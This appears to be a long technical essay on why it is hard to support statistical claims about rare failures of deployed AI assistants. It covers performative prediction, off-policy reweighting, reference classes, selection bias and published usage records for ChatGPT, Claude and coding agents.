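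Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, go further and let each round's distribution depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. They note that without restrictions these distributions may have no well-defined limit, whichever models the company deploys. They still prove that if a company updates its model with a suitable learning algorithm, its average loss will end up almost as low as that of the best single model on the same data. This result doesn't give a failure probability, because it compares the alternatives on data that the company's own models brought about, and the best single model might still fail often.

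### What carries over to conversational AI

The basic idea applies even more strongly to language models, because a model's output becomes part of its next input, while a bank's prediction affects future data through interest rates and people's reactions to them. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) applies the framework to language-model systems that help to produce their own training data. As with the bank's model, nobody can observe $D(\theta)$ until $\theta$ is deployed, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe as the main difficulty in finding an optimal model.

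Other assumptions are harder to keep. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard framework assumes an equilibrium is reached but doesn't specify how long this takes. Drivers might adjust to new route recommendations within hours, but loan applicants could take years to adjust to a bank's new model. If a company replaces its assistant every few months, users may never finish adjusting to any one version.

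The framework also attributes every change to the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes shifts that a model causes from shifts that come from outside. In a hospital, an ageing population changes who arrives whatever software the hospital uses, while a triage model's decisions may also change who arrives. A coding assistant is exposed to both kinds of shift, since new programming libraries appear whether or not anyone deploys it. Farina and Perdomo consider several companies deploying models, where the data each company receives depends on all the deployed models. A coding assistant's inputs could then change because a competitor improved its product.

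Most of the convergence results also assume that small changes in the parameters cause small changes in the distribution, and that the loss is strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). Neural networks don't have losses of that shape. The distance between parameters is also a poor guide to how users will react, because users see only outputs, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note. An operator can change those outputs completely by rewriting the system prompt, without changing any parameters.

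A different kind of smoothness holds within a conversation. Suppose two models face the same users, and after every possible history their random outputs can be paired so that they differ at most 1 percent of the time. The two conversations are then identical until the models' outputs first differ. Over 20 turns, the chance that they ever differ is at most $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18 percent, so no event can be more than about 18 percentage points more likely with one model than with the other. That bound may be tight enough for predicting the share of short replies, but it is far too loose for a claim about one failure in a million.

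Nobody seems to have measured a distribution map in the real world. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that did so by deploying a series of models and recording the resulting distributions. They add that this would be expensive and possibly unethical, and would cover only the models deployed. Researchers have used invented maps, or real data with an invented reaction added, so the framework shows what can happen but not how large the effects are.

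### Why old logs are hard to reweight

A company that wants to replace model A with model B usually has plenty of logs from A. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021) treats the testing of dialogue systems as off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one policy would perform from records made under another. The classic method is importance sampling. It counts each recorded trajectory $\tau$ with a weight $W$, equal to its probability under B divided by its probability under A. When the environment replies in the same way to both models, its factors cancel:

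$$W(\tau)=\frac{P_B(\tau)}{P_A(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_B(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_A(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

where $h_t$ is the model's input at turn $t$. This is a remarkable result, because the company needs to know nothing about $\mu$. In the clarifying-question example, conversations with a question get a weight of $0.05/0.40=0.125$, and the others get $0.95/0.60\approx1.58$. The weighted share of short replies in A's logs is then $0.36\times0.125+0.12\times1.58\approx0.235$, which is exactly right for B.

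Longer conversations are a problem because the ratios multiply. If the ratio can reach 2 at each turn, the weight of a 20-turn conversation can reach $2^{20}$, or about one million. Suppose A chooses between two responses with equal chance at every turn, and B always gives the first. The ratio is 2 when A gives the first response and 0 otherwise. Only about one in a million of A's 20-turn conversations matches B at every turn, so ten million logged conversations contain about ten usable ones.

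The table adds two less extreme cases, in which the ratio at each turn takes one of two values with equal chance. Statisticians often measure the loss of information by the average squared weight, which is roughly the number of logged conversations needed to provide as much information as one real conversation with B.

| Ratio at each turn | Largest weight, 20 turns | Logged conversations per real one, 20 turns | Logged conversations per real one, 200 turns |
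|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 1.1 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 7 |
| 0.5 or 1.5 | 3,325 | 87 | about 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0 or 2 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | about 2 × 10⁶⁰ |

With ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, a company that needs three million clean conversations to support a claim of one failure in a million would need about 260 million logged ones. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) describes the general trade-off, which is that importance sampling is right on average but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

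A language model makes a decision at every token. Shen and colleagues study training on responses from a slightly older version of the model, and they observe that even small differences per token compound into extreme weights over a long response. The usual remedies accept some bias to reduce variance, for example by capping the ratios or taking their geometric mean. The geometric mean would turn a weight of $2^{20}$ over 20 turns into 2, the same as for a single turn with a ratio of 2. Shen and colleagues' own method gradually fades out extreme weights, and it kept training stable even with responses from much older versions of the model. Biased weights may be tolerable in training, where the result only has to improve the model, but if they are used to estimate a failure probability, their bias makes the claimed probability inaccurate.

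*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) weights single steps instead of whole trajectories, using how often each model visits each state. This works well when many paths lead to the same state, as in a board game where different move orders reach the same position. In a conversation, the state is the entire text so far, and only one path leads to it. The ratio for a single step is then the product of all the earlier ratios, so the method gains nothing unless someone can group different texts together safely. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) analyses this branching case and proves a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. Part of that limit comes from the environment's randomness and can't be removed without extra knowledge.

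Reweighting also can't recover what the logs don't contain. Suppose model A asks a question exactly when a request is ambiguous. Its logs show how users with ambiguous requests respond to questions, but not how they would respond to the confident attempt that model B would make. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves a result of this kind for predictive models: if the features fully determine the old model's predictions, the data generally can't separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the features. Randomness in the predictions helps if the predictions were recorded. Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, which is useful here, but a response with a one-in-a-billion chance is effectively absent from most logs.

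The size of these errors for real assistants has to be measured. But even with unlimited logs, the environment's factors cancel only if the environment responds in the same way to both models. If B's release changes what people ask or what web pages contain, the weights are wrong.

### The whole deployment as one trajectory

So far each conversation has been a separate draw, but different users' conversations can be connected through shared code, documents and tools, or through habits that users pick up and pass on. The product formula can account for these connections if the trajectory covers the whole deployment, with every conversation in the order it happened. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem still gives exactly one distribution for each model and environment, but it is a distribution over entire deployments, and the company sees one draw from it.

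To get probabilities from a single long record, an analyst has to assume that averages over time reveal them. The usual assumption is that the process is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties don't change over time. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017) notes that in any stationary process the relative frequency of each kind of item converges. A weaker assumption is enough. The process can have a weekly cycle, for example, as long as its long-run averages converge.

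Without a condition like this, frequencies may never converge. Suppose a coding assistant gets only web projects for one week, only data analysis for the next two, only web projects for the next four, and so on, doubling each time. The share of web projects in the record will swing between about one third and two thirds forever, even though every week has a definite distribution.

Stationarity isn't enough either, because a frequency can converge to a number that is not the probability. Suppose agents choose between two software libraries in proportion to how often each appears in public code, and every task adds one public example of the library it used. Each library starts with one example. By symmetry, every task has a one-half probability of using the first library. This process, known as Pólya's urn, is stationary, and the share of tasks that use the first library converges. But the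 limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, depending mostly on what the first few agents chose. If only the first library causes failures, two deployments with the same model and the same kind of users might settle at failure rates that differ by a factor of ten.

This is why *Learning from dependent observations* (2007) warns that not every stationary process obeys a law of large numbers, the theorem that lets people read frequencies as probabilities. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) considers a simpler case, a process that picks one of two distributions at random and follows it forever. The observed frequency may be right for predicting the rest of the same deployment, but it would be wrong for a second launch, where the early choices could go the other way.

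Weak dependence, the assumption that the influence of any one event on later ones fades, rules out such cases. How fast the influence fades also determines how precisely a record can estimate an average. If the correlation between two tasks' outcomes is 0.99 for neighbouring tasks and shrinks by a further 1 percent with each task in between, a million tasks give about as precise an average as 5,000 independent ones. For the agents that copy public code, the influence of the first few choices never fades, and no amount of further data from that deployment would reveal that the shares could have been different.

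## Whether any true distribution lies behind the data

The product formula for trajectories needs the environment's probabilities, such as the chance that a particular programmer complains after seeing a particular diagram. The programmer will either complain or not, but it is much less clear that there is a true chance of a complaint. Höltgen and Williamson (2026), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions in the Social World*, argue that there isn't, and that researchers who make predictions about people should stop assuming a true distribution, even as an idealisation.

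### The argument against a true distribution

Höltgen and Williamson begin with games of chance, where the belief in objective probabilities is strongest. A roulette wheel seems to have correct odds because almost nothing a gambler can learn changes them. (Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon did beat casinos with a hand-made device, so even these odds depend on what the player knows.) The probability of the programmer's complaint, by contrast, changes if we learn that she has a deadline in an hour, and again if we learn that she dislikes diagrams. Even if quantum physics makes the world indeterministic, the physical chance of a complaint would depend on minute details that nobody can observe, so it couldn't be the number that testers estimate.

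If the true distribution is defined as a count of everyone in some population over some period, it depends on which population and period are chosen. Höltgen and Williamson trained models to predict income from US census data, using either 2017 alone or 2014 to 2017, and compared their predictions for 2018. The tuned models' predictions differed by at least 10 percent for about a tenth of people. The models were nearly equally accurate, so accuracy gave no reason to call one period's probabilities the true ones.

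Detailed inputs also make the tally erratic. Suppose only three of millions of borrowers share a very favourable profile, and two of them default. The tally gives a default probability of two thirds, but a fourth such borrower would move it to a half or three quarters. Lenders don't want to learn a number like that. Long conversations are a more extreme case, because almost every one occurs only once. A tally of a year's complete conversations gives each the same tiny probability and gives zero to everything else, including nearly all of next year's conversations.

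A set of conversations has a failure rate even if no conversation ever repeats. If a thousand out of a billion fail, the rate is one in a million. The choice of population and period matters more to a reliability claim than whether conversations repeat. If an update to a popular library in October doubles an assistant's failures, its failure rate for the whole year will differ from its rate for December, though both are correct.

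### One conversation in several classes

Suppose a payroll clerk in Lisbon, sixty turns into a conversation in Portuguese, asks the coding assistant for a large migration of old code. The operator has a log of 100 million tasks. The failure rates are the same as in the earlier example, one in ten thousand for large migrations and one in ten million for small edits. All these numbers are invented.

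| Class that contains the clerk's task | Tasks in the log | Failures | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 100,000,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Tasks in Portuguese | 2,000,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Tasks more than 50 turns into a conversation | 500,000 | 5 | 10 |
| Large migrations | 100,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Large migrations in Portuguese after more than 50 turns | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A reference class is the set of cases within which someone counts a frequency and calls it a probability. In 1866, John Venn described the difficulty of choosing one. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts a definition from the philosopher Alan Hájek, in which the reference class problem arises when a case belongs to two classes with different rates and neither class contains the other. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That doesn't settle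 which class to use here, because the classes for language, length and type of task overlap without any one containing another, and the class that combines them has only three members. Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of the problem also affect people who don't define probabilities as frequencies.

The operator may care only about the average failure rate over all tasks, not about the clerk in particular. For the year in the log, that average is 0.2 per million. But the same problem arises when the operator uses this log to predict another year. Suppose large migrations become ten times as common, while the share of long conversations stays the same. The overall rate will rise to 1.1 per million if failure rates stay constant for each type of task, but will remain 0.2 if they stay constant for each length of conversation. The operator has to decide which classes keep their rates, and can't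 determine that from one year's log.

Roth and Tolbert accept that nobody can determine one individual's probability this way, but they argue that the problem shrinks for someone who makes many predictions. Suppose two models of failure match the data on every class checked so far but disagree about many tasks. The tasks where the first model's prediction is higher form a new reference class. An analyst can count the failures in that class, find that at least one model is wrong there, and correct that model. After enough repetitions, no two equally well-supported models differ substantially on a large share of tasks.

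Their definition of "substantially" is hard to apply to rare failures. Two predictions disagree if they differ by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, and the disagreement matters if it affects at least a share $\epsilon$ of cases. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model that gives every migration a failure probability of 100 in a million would count as agreeing with one that gives 1 in a million. A tolerance small enough to separate them would require an enormous amount of data. Höltgen and Williamson object more fundamentally that the method assumes analysts can keep drawing from one stable distribution, so that the same kinds of people recur. In practice, the predictions are about different people from those in the data.

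### Counting a finite population

Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century statistician, noticed that the same crimes recurred at nearly the same rate every year, and tried to find the laws behind this. Höltgen and Williamson think that belief in data-generating distributions repeats his mistake, because counting alone can explain such regularities. If 20 of 200 conversations failed, there are about $10^{59}$ ways to divide the 200 into two groups of 100, and in more than nine tenths of them each group contains between 6 and 14 failures. Most ways of splitting a large population in half give two similar groups, whether or not a random process produced the population.

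They use this idea to rework a theorem by Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory. Vapnik assumed that data points are i.i.d. draws from a distribution, and showed that a model's error rate on its training data is usually close to its error rate under that distribution. In the new version there is only a fixed collection of $l+k$ data points, from which someone takes $l$ for training. Consider all the models in a class with VC dimension $h$, which measures how many different patterns the class can fit. If $k\ge l>2/\epsilon$, the share of possible draws in which any of these models has error rates on the training points and the remaining points that differ by more than $\epsilon$ is less than

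$$9\,\frac{(2l)^h}{h!}\,e^{-\epsilon^2 l/4}$$

With $h=10$, 200,000 training points and $\epsilon=0.05$, fewer than one draw in 7,000 has such a gap. So the central result about learning from data holds almost unchanged without any distribution. But the bound is too loose for rare failures. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, even four trillion training points would reduce the exponential factor only to about 0.37.

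A tester with one finished model can count more directly. Suppose a log contains a billion conversations, $K$ of which failed, and the tester picks three million at random and finds no failures. The share of possible samples that miss all $K$ failures is about $(1-0.003)^K$, which drops below 5 percent when $K$ reaches about 1,000. The tester can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that at most about one conversation in a million failed. This is the same $3/n$ rule, but here it requires no assumption about how users behave.

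When a tester draws a random sample from a log, the only probability needed comes from the tester's random number generator, which makes every sample equally likely. Meng (2022), in *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*, calls this a "design" probability, and distinguishes it from "divine" probabilities, which nature supposedly uses to generate data, and "device" probabilities, which analysts introduce as tools.

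### Samples that nobody drew at random

Companies and outside researchers often have only the conversations that users agreed to share, or the failures that users chose to report. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an average from such a sample. Let $N$ be the size of the population, $n$ the size of the sample, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation in the population of the quantity of interest, which here is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, across the whole population, between failing and being in the sample. Then

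$$\text{sample mean}-\text{population mean}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma$$

This is pure algebra and requires no assumption about randomness. Suppose there are a billion conversations, a million of them are in the sample, the true failure rate is 0.001, and the correlation is 0.001 in size. The square root is about 31.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.0316, so the error is

$$0.001\times31.6\times0.0316\approx0.001$$

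The error is about as large as the failure rate. A representative sample would contain 1,000 failures, but this one contains 1,999 if the correlation is positive and one if it is negative. A tester who treated the sample with one failure as random would apply the rule for a single failure and claim that the rate is below 4.7 in a million, when it is really 1,000 in a million.

With these numbers, a correlation of magnitude 0.001 implies a much stronger bias if it is negative than if it is positive. The positive correlation requires failed conversations to be only about twice as likely as others to enter the sample, which could easily happen if annoyed users report problems. The negative one is close to the lowest value possible and requires almost every failed conversation to stay out. This could still happen if, for example, users share conversations only when they are pleased with the result.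 Meng warns that correlations between rare events have narrow limits, so they can look small when the bias is severe.

In this example, a random sample of about 1,000 conversations would be as accurate as the full biased dataset, so biased selection has reduced the effective sample size by 99.9 percent. Meng estimates from the 2016 US presidential election that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in a survey was about −0.005. With that correlation, 2.3 million responses would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

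A company can't calculate the correlation from the sample alone, because every conversation in it has the same value for inclusion. Pollsters learn their error when the votes are counted. An operator with a complete log can learn its error sooner by drawing a random sample from the log, but outside researchers with donated conversations usually can't. The formula also assumes that outcomes are recorded correctly, so it leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

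### Testing on whatever users happen to produce

Meng's formula concerns an average over a badly recorded population. A tester may also want to know how a model performs on cases that users rarely produce. Nickel (2024) proves in *No free delivery service* that testers often can't learn this from passively collected data, meaning data taken as a social system happens to supply them.

People's opinions of films can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Users have rated only a few films each, so most cells are empty. Nickel assumes that the full table has rank at most $k$, which means that $k$ numbers for each user and $k$ for each film are enough to determine every opinion. If $k$ is eight, a user who has rated five films supplies only five equations for eight unknown numbers, so infinitely many complete tables fit the data. The exact condition for the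 data to determine a single table is that every user and every film must belong to a group whose members all have at least $k$ ratings within the group.

Nickel proves that when this condition fails, no estimate from the data, even one that corrects for biased selection, can bound a model's error over all the cells. Real data usually don't meet the condition, because a few users and films account for most ratings. With numbers that match a well-known collection of book ratings, testing is valid for every user at rank 8, for 11 percent of users at rank 20, and for 0.2 percent at rank 100. More data of the same kind help very slowly. In one of Nickel's calculations, with ten million items, a randomly chosen item would take at least $2\times10^{21}$ ratings on average to appear once.

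Nickel also fitted 100 different tables of rank 50 to MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings. All of them matched the known ratings closely. For half of the empty cells, the largest disagreement between tables was more than 77 percent of the range of values. A test on the known ratings could not have shown which table was right.

The proof makes two strong assumptions, and both matter for an AI company. It gives every cell equal weight, so a film that a user would never watch counts as much as a favourite. It also treats all tables that fit the data as equally likely. Strictly, no probability distribution is uniform over an unbounded set of tables, so the result must be understood as a limit, though Nickel has a version for bounded values. A company that wants the failure rate on the requests users actually send doesn't need equal weights, and Nickel agrees that testing on the distribution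 that produced the data is still possible.

Unlike the film researcher, the company can also write a request that no user has sent, run the model on it and check the answer, so it can fill many of the empty cells itself. This works for a script that either runs or crashes, but less well when success depends on how a particular person would react twenty turns later, because only that person can fill the cell. Nickel's result is most relevant to a release that changes what people ask for, since rare requests may then become common before the company has learned much about them.

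### Defences of the distribution

A defender can accept much of this and still keep the distribution as a useful idealisation. Höltgen and Williamson allow this idealisation for gambling devices. They also say that not all of their arguments carry over to language modelling, because many languages may be stable enough to make the assumption harmless. That concession helps more with predicting the next word in a text than with predicting how many people will ask for migrations, which depends on what people are doing as well as how they write.

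An analyst can check whether the idealisation holds for broad groups of requests by comparing their frequencies from week to week. The same check doesn't work for whole conversations because they don't recur, so the analyst has to group them. As with the counts of web fetches, a group's frequency can stay the same while its contents change. Such changes may matter little for common mistakes, such as misreading a vague request, but a one-in-a-million failure is more likely to depend on something the grouping ignores.

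Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who thought that probabilities exist only as people's judgements, offered a different defence. People do make such judgements about single events. According to an article in Scientific American, US military leaders gave a planned invasion of Cuba a 30 percent chance of success, though they had no population of similar invasions to count. De Finetti asked what follows if someone regards a sequence of outcomes as exchangeable, meaning that they would give the same probability to the same outcomes in any other order. He proved that for an endless sequence, this person must treat the outcomes as i.i.d. with an unknown failure probability $p$. The probability of any particular sequence of $n$ outcomes with $k$ failures is then

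$$\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dM(p)$$

where $M$ describes the person's opinion about $p$. The analyst can therefore use the usual formulas without believing that $p$ exists in the world. But the answer depends on $M$. Suppose two analysts see a million conversations without a failure. One started with all values of $p$ equally likely, and now gives the next conversation a failure chance of about one in a million. The other started out 50 percent confident that the model never fails and otherwise agreed with the first, and now gives a chance of about one in a trillion. Both made the same judgement of exchangeability and saw the same record.

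The turns within a long conversation are not exchangeable, because a complaint about a diagram has to come after the diagram. Whole conversations might be exchangeable for an analyst who knows nothing that distinguishes them. But an operator knows details such as the date of each conversation and which model took part, and would have little reason to judge the conversations before and after a change of model exchangeable, since the change was meant to make them different. Even when it is reasonable to judge conversations exchangeable, $p$ may describe only one deployment. In the earlier example of agents that copy popular code, each launch produces an exchangeable sequence of library choices, but another launch could settle at a different share.

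Other theorists work with a set of distributions, which gives a range of failure probabilities instead of a single number. This avoids false precision, but they still need a reason to exclude some distributions. If a model fails on at least one input and succeeds on another, the set of all distributions allows any failure probability from 0 to 1. An operator might use years of stable records to justify a narrow set for short requests. For long conversations with a new model, the set has to allow for how users will respond to outputs they have never seen, so the operator can use old logs to rule out far fewer distributions.

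### Conversations that do not exist yet

A random sample from last year's log supports a claim about last year, but the statistician W. Edwards Deming thought claims about the future need different treatment. In *On a classification of the problems of statistical inference* (Deming, 1942), he separated predictions about a product that already exists from predictions about one that may not exist yet. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975), he called the corresponding studies enumerative and analytic. Valuing an inventory is enumerative, because the goods are there to count. Testing a drug or a manufacturing process is analytic, because the aim is to decide what to do next. According to an abstract from the Deming Institute, more sampling can reduce the sampling error of an enumerative study to any level, but it is impossible to compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic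 study.

Releasing a model is an analytic problem in Deming's sense. A finite population still helps, because it gives a claim about failure rates a clear meaning. For example, the claim that fewer than one in a million of next year's conversations will fail makes no reference to a distribution, and it will turn out true or false by the end of the year, provided people agree on what counts as a conversation and a failure.

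Suppose we put last year's and next year's conversations into one population and treat last year's as the sample. In the example with 200 conversations and 20 failures, fewer than one split in a million puts all 20 failures into the second half. But if a new library version appears on 1 January and causes all of them, dividing the conversations by date produces exactly that split. The theorem about finite populations applies to most splits, but it gives no reason to think the split between past and future is typical. Assuming that all splits are equally likely is a judgement of exchangeability. Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge that without some assumption about the future, nobody can know how good a prediction will be in absolute terms. They argue that talking about populations at least makes such assumptions concrete enough to test. For instance, an operator could state that migrations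 will stay below 1 percent of tasks and check this every month.

A further problem is that the theorem assumes draws from a fixed population, but next year's conversations depend on which model the company releases, as the distribution map expresses. If the company releases model A, the conversations that people would have had with model B never happen, so there is no finite population in which to count B's failures. One could define B's failure rate by the conversations that would have taken place, but it is doubtful that there is a fact about exactly what each user would have typed. Anyone who rejects true distributions because nothing in the world singles one out should probably doubt these hypothetical conversations for the same reason.

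The company could release both models and assign users to them at random. This would produce conversations with each model and a design probability for comparing them. But the company would have the result only after real users had used both models, and it would cover only the weeks of the trial. If users of A and B share code or advice, the results for B would also differ from what they would be if everyone used B.

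## What usage records show about changing users and inputs

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that requests for help with writing fell from 36 to 24 percent of ChatGPT messages between July 2024 and July 2025, while requests for practical guidance stayed at about 29 percent. An operator who expected the 2024 mix to continue would have overestimated the share of writing requests by half. Usage records can show how much use has changed, but only for the people and categories they cover.

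### What the records cover

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. A language model then assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Nobody on the research team read the messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues the series to September 2026.

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on the use of its Claude models. It covers both the chat service Claude.ai and the API, through which other software calls the models. The January report (Anthropic, 2026) gives results for November 2025. The March report (Anthropic, 2026) compares those results with a week in February, and the June report (Anthropic, 2026) uses small daily samples instead of week-long ones.

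Outsiders can't reanalyse the conversations behind these reports. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) avoided this problem in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a separate study with the same main title, by paying people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories. Two other papers cover agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the use of Codex, and *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines a day of traffic from three deployed agents.

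| Record | Period | Sample | Main exclusions | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | May 2024 to June 2025 | 1.1 million conversations | Company and education accounts, logged-out users, declared minors, people who opted out of training, deleted chats, banned accounts | 24 fixed categories |
| OpenAI, Signals | July 2024 to September 2026 | Messages from individual accounts | Company accounts and Codex | Topic, purpose and type of request |
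| Anthropic, March 2026 | 5 to 12 February 2026 | A million conversations from Claude.ai and the API | API traffic routed through other companies | A US government catalogue of work tasks |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Spring 2026 | A slice of each day's conversations | API traffic routed through other companies | Clusters of similar requests; more than 30 types of output |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | December 2022 to February 2026 | 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people | Anyone not recruited through one site for paid online tasks | OpenAI's and Anthropic's categories, plus clusters found in the data |
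| Johnston and colleagues | Up to June 2026 | Codex and ChatGPT accounts, including OpenAI's own staff | Other companies' products | Automated labels for tasks and types of user |
| Chang and colleagues | 24 hours | 178,799 agent sessions | Everything outside that day | Counts of tokens, searches and web addresses |

### New users or new habits

In June 2024, 53 percent of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to paid work. A year later the share was 73 percent, and daily traffic had grown from 451 million messages to 2.6 billion. Chatterji and colleagues grouped people by sign-up date to see whether casual users had arrived or existing users had changed what they asked for. Newer groups sent a higher share of non-work messages, but the share also rose within each group. Among people who had joined by mid-2024, it stayed close to the share for all users.

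As a hypothetical example, suppose the share among existing users rose from 53 to 70 percent, and the share among new users, who now send half of all messages, is 76 percent. The overall share is then 73 percent, and 17 points of the 20-point increase would have occurred without any new users.

A change within a group doesn't prove that individuals changed. The study leaves out company accounts, so if people moved their work to one, their group's non-work share would rise even if they still asked AI systems for the same things.

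Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared each person's first three active months with their last three, a median of 20 months apart, for 449 people. The share of conversations labelled "expressing", meaning that the user mainly shares feelings, statements or reflections, rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, and it rose for 81 percent of people. New users can't explain this increase, because both periods cover the same people.

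However, the "expressing" label is often wrong. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 35 percent of the conversations with that label belonged in the category, although the classifier caught 78 percent of those that did. If these rates hold generally, a labelled share of 20 percent corresponds to a true share of about 9 percent ($0.20\times0.35/0.78$). Nearly all the "expressing" conversations that the researcher read in full also contained a request, such as a list of symptoms followed by a question about a medicine. Users may have learned that personal details get them better answers, or newer models may have prompted them to say more. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella can't tell which from their data, and finding out would take an experiment.

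OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users send 50 percent more messages per day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The second increase doesn't necessarily mean that users' habits changed, because the count is cumulative and can't fall. Someone whose requests all came from one fixed distribution would also keep making rare kinds of request for the first time.

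Anthropic found that people who had joined Claude.ai a year earlier used it for personal matters in 38 percent of conversations, against 44 percent for the newest users. Anthropic compared different people at one moment, and it points out that those who joined a year ago and then quit are missing. The difference therefore may not mean that people turn towards work as they gain experience, which would be the opposite of what happened within ChatGPT's sign-up groups.

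ChatGPT's user population has changed. In its first few months, about 80 percent of active users had typically masculine names, but by June 2025, 48 percent did. By mid-2026, more than half of active users mainly used a language other than English. Broad categories of use don't necessarily change abruptly when the population does. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes the balance between work and other uses as continuing on its earlier trend while the mix of users widened.

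### New products

A new product can create inputs that no earlier log contains. Messages about images and other media spiked after ChatGPT gained new image-generation features in April 2025, then settled at a higher level than before. The timing makes the new features the obvious explanation for the spike. These messages made up 2 percent of the total in July 2024 and just over 7 percent a year later. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gives 7.8 percent after another image release in April 2026.

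Gradual moves between products are harder to recognise. Technical help fell from 12 to about 5 percent of ChatGPT messages, and Chatterji and colleagues suspect that programmers were switching to the API and to coding agents, which their sample omits. Anthropic can observe both chat and API use, and between August 2025 and February 2026 the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18 percent on Claude.ai and rose by 14 percent in the API. A company that looked only at its chat logs might conclude that coding failures mattered less, when the coding had moved to a setting with less human supervision.

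How closely people supervise the model differs greatly between products. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77 percent of business uses of the API as automation, in which people hand over a task with little further input, compared with about half of uses on Claude.ai. According to the June 2026 report, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The median session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contains a single human prompt.

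Anthropic also rated autonomy from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more than chat and Cowork, and about two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. Claude Code sessions more often run on the strongest models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained among sessions that used Sonnet, a mid-range model. So the product seems to affect how people work even when the model stays the same, although people who choose a coding agent may already have been more inclined to delegate.

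Agents have also spread quickly. Johnston and colleagues report that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Many of the new users are not programmers. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the number of non-developers using Codex on individual accounts had risen 137-fold since August 2025.

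How much this has changed OpenAI's traffic depends on whether one counts users or output tokens. Fewer than 1 percent of active individual users had used Codex in the preceding four weeks, but it produced 16.5 percent of the output tokens for individual accounts. In organisations, 17.3 percent of users had used Codex, and it produced 63.3 percent of the output tokens. An operational profile of individual accounts would therefore give agents less than 1 percent of the weight if it counted users, but about a sixth if it counted output tokens.

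Researchers can use these records to distinguish new users from continuing ones and to date a sudden change, but not to tell the effects of better models from those of users' learned habits, because both changed for everyone at the same time. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that changes on Claude.ai coincided with better models, new features and a broader user base.

### What agents read

The user's words can be a tiny part of an agent's input. In one session that Chang and colleagues traced, standing instructions, tool descriptions and similar material made up 99.7 percent of the first input. At step 261, the input was 166,721 tokens and the output was 151. The model's earlier reasoning, its tool calls and their results made up 84.3 percent of that input.

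Sorting this session by topic would have missed most of what determined its inputs. If the operator rewrote the instructions overnight, almost every token of the first input could change even if users kept asking for the same things. Chang and colleagues recorded only one day, so we can't tell from their traces how often this happens.

Input lengths look more regular than input contents. *Observation, Not Prediction* (Ding, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that agent runs typically start with tens of thousands of tokens and then add only hundreds per turn, although the length of each output is hard to predict. The runs came from one model on a set of standard coding problems, so real projects may be less regular. Even if the pattern holds, it is more useful for allocating computer memory than for predicting failures.

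Most tool results came from a minority of distinct requests. One of the three agents, which answered questions by searching the web, made 373,678 searches in a day. The 27 percent of distinct queries that recurred accounted for 67.3 percent of those searches. Another agent fetched web pages, and 24 percent of the distinct addresses accounted for 64 percent of its 4,389 fetches. A tester could inspect the popular pages one by one, but a single misleading page among them could cause failures in many sessions at once.

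AI systems produce some of what agents read. The clearest case is an agent's summary of its own history. Chang and colleagues counted 3,170 such summaries in 35,037 coding sessions, and 99 percent shortened the context by more than 70 percent.

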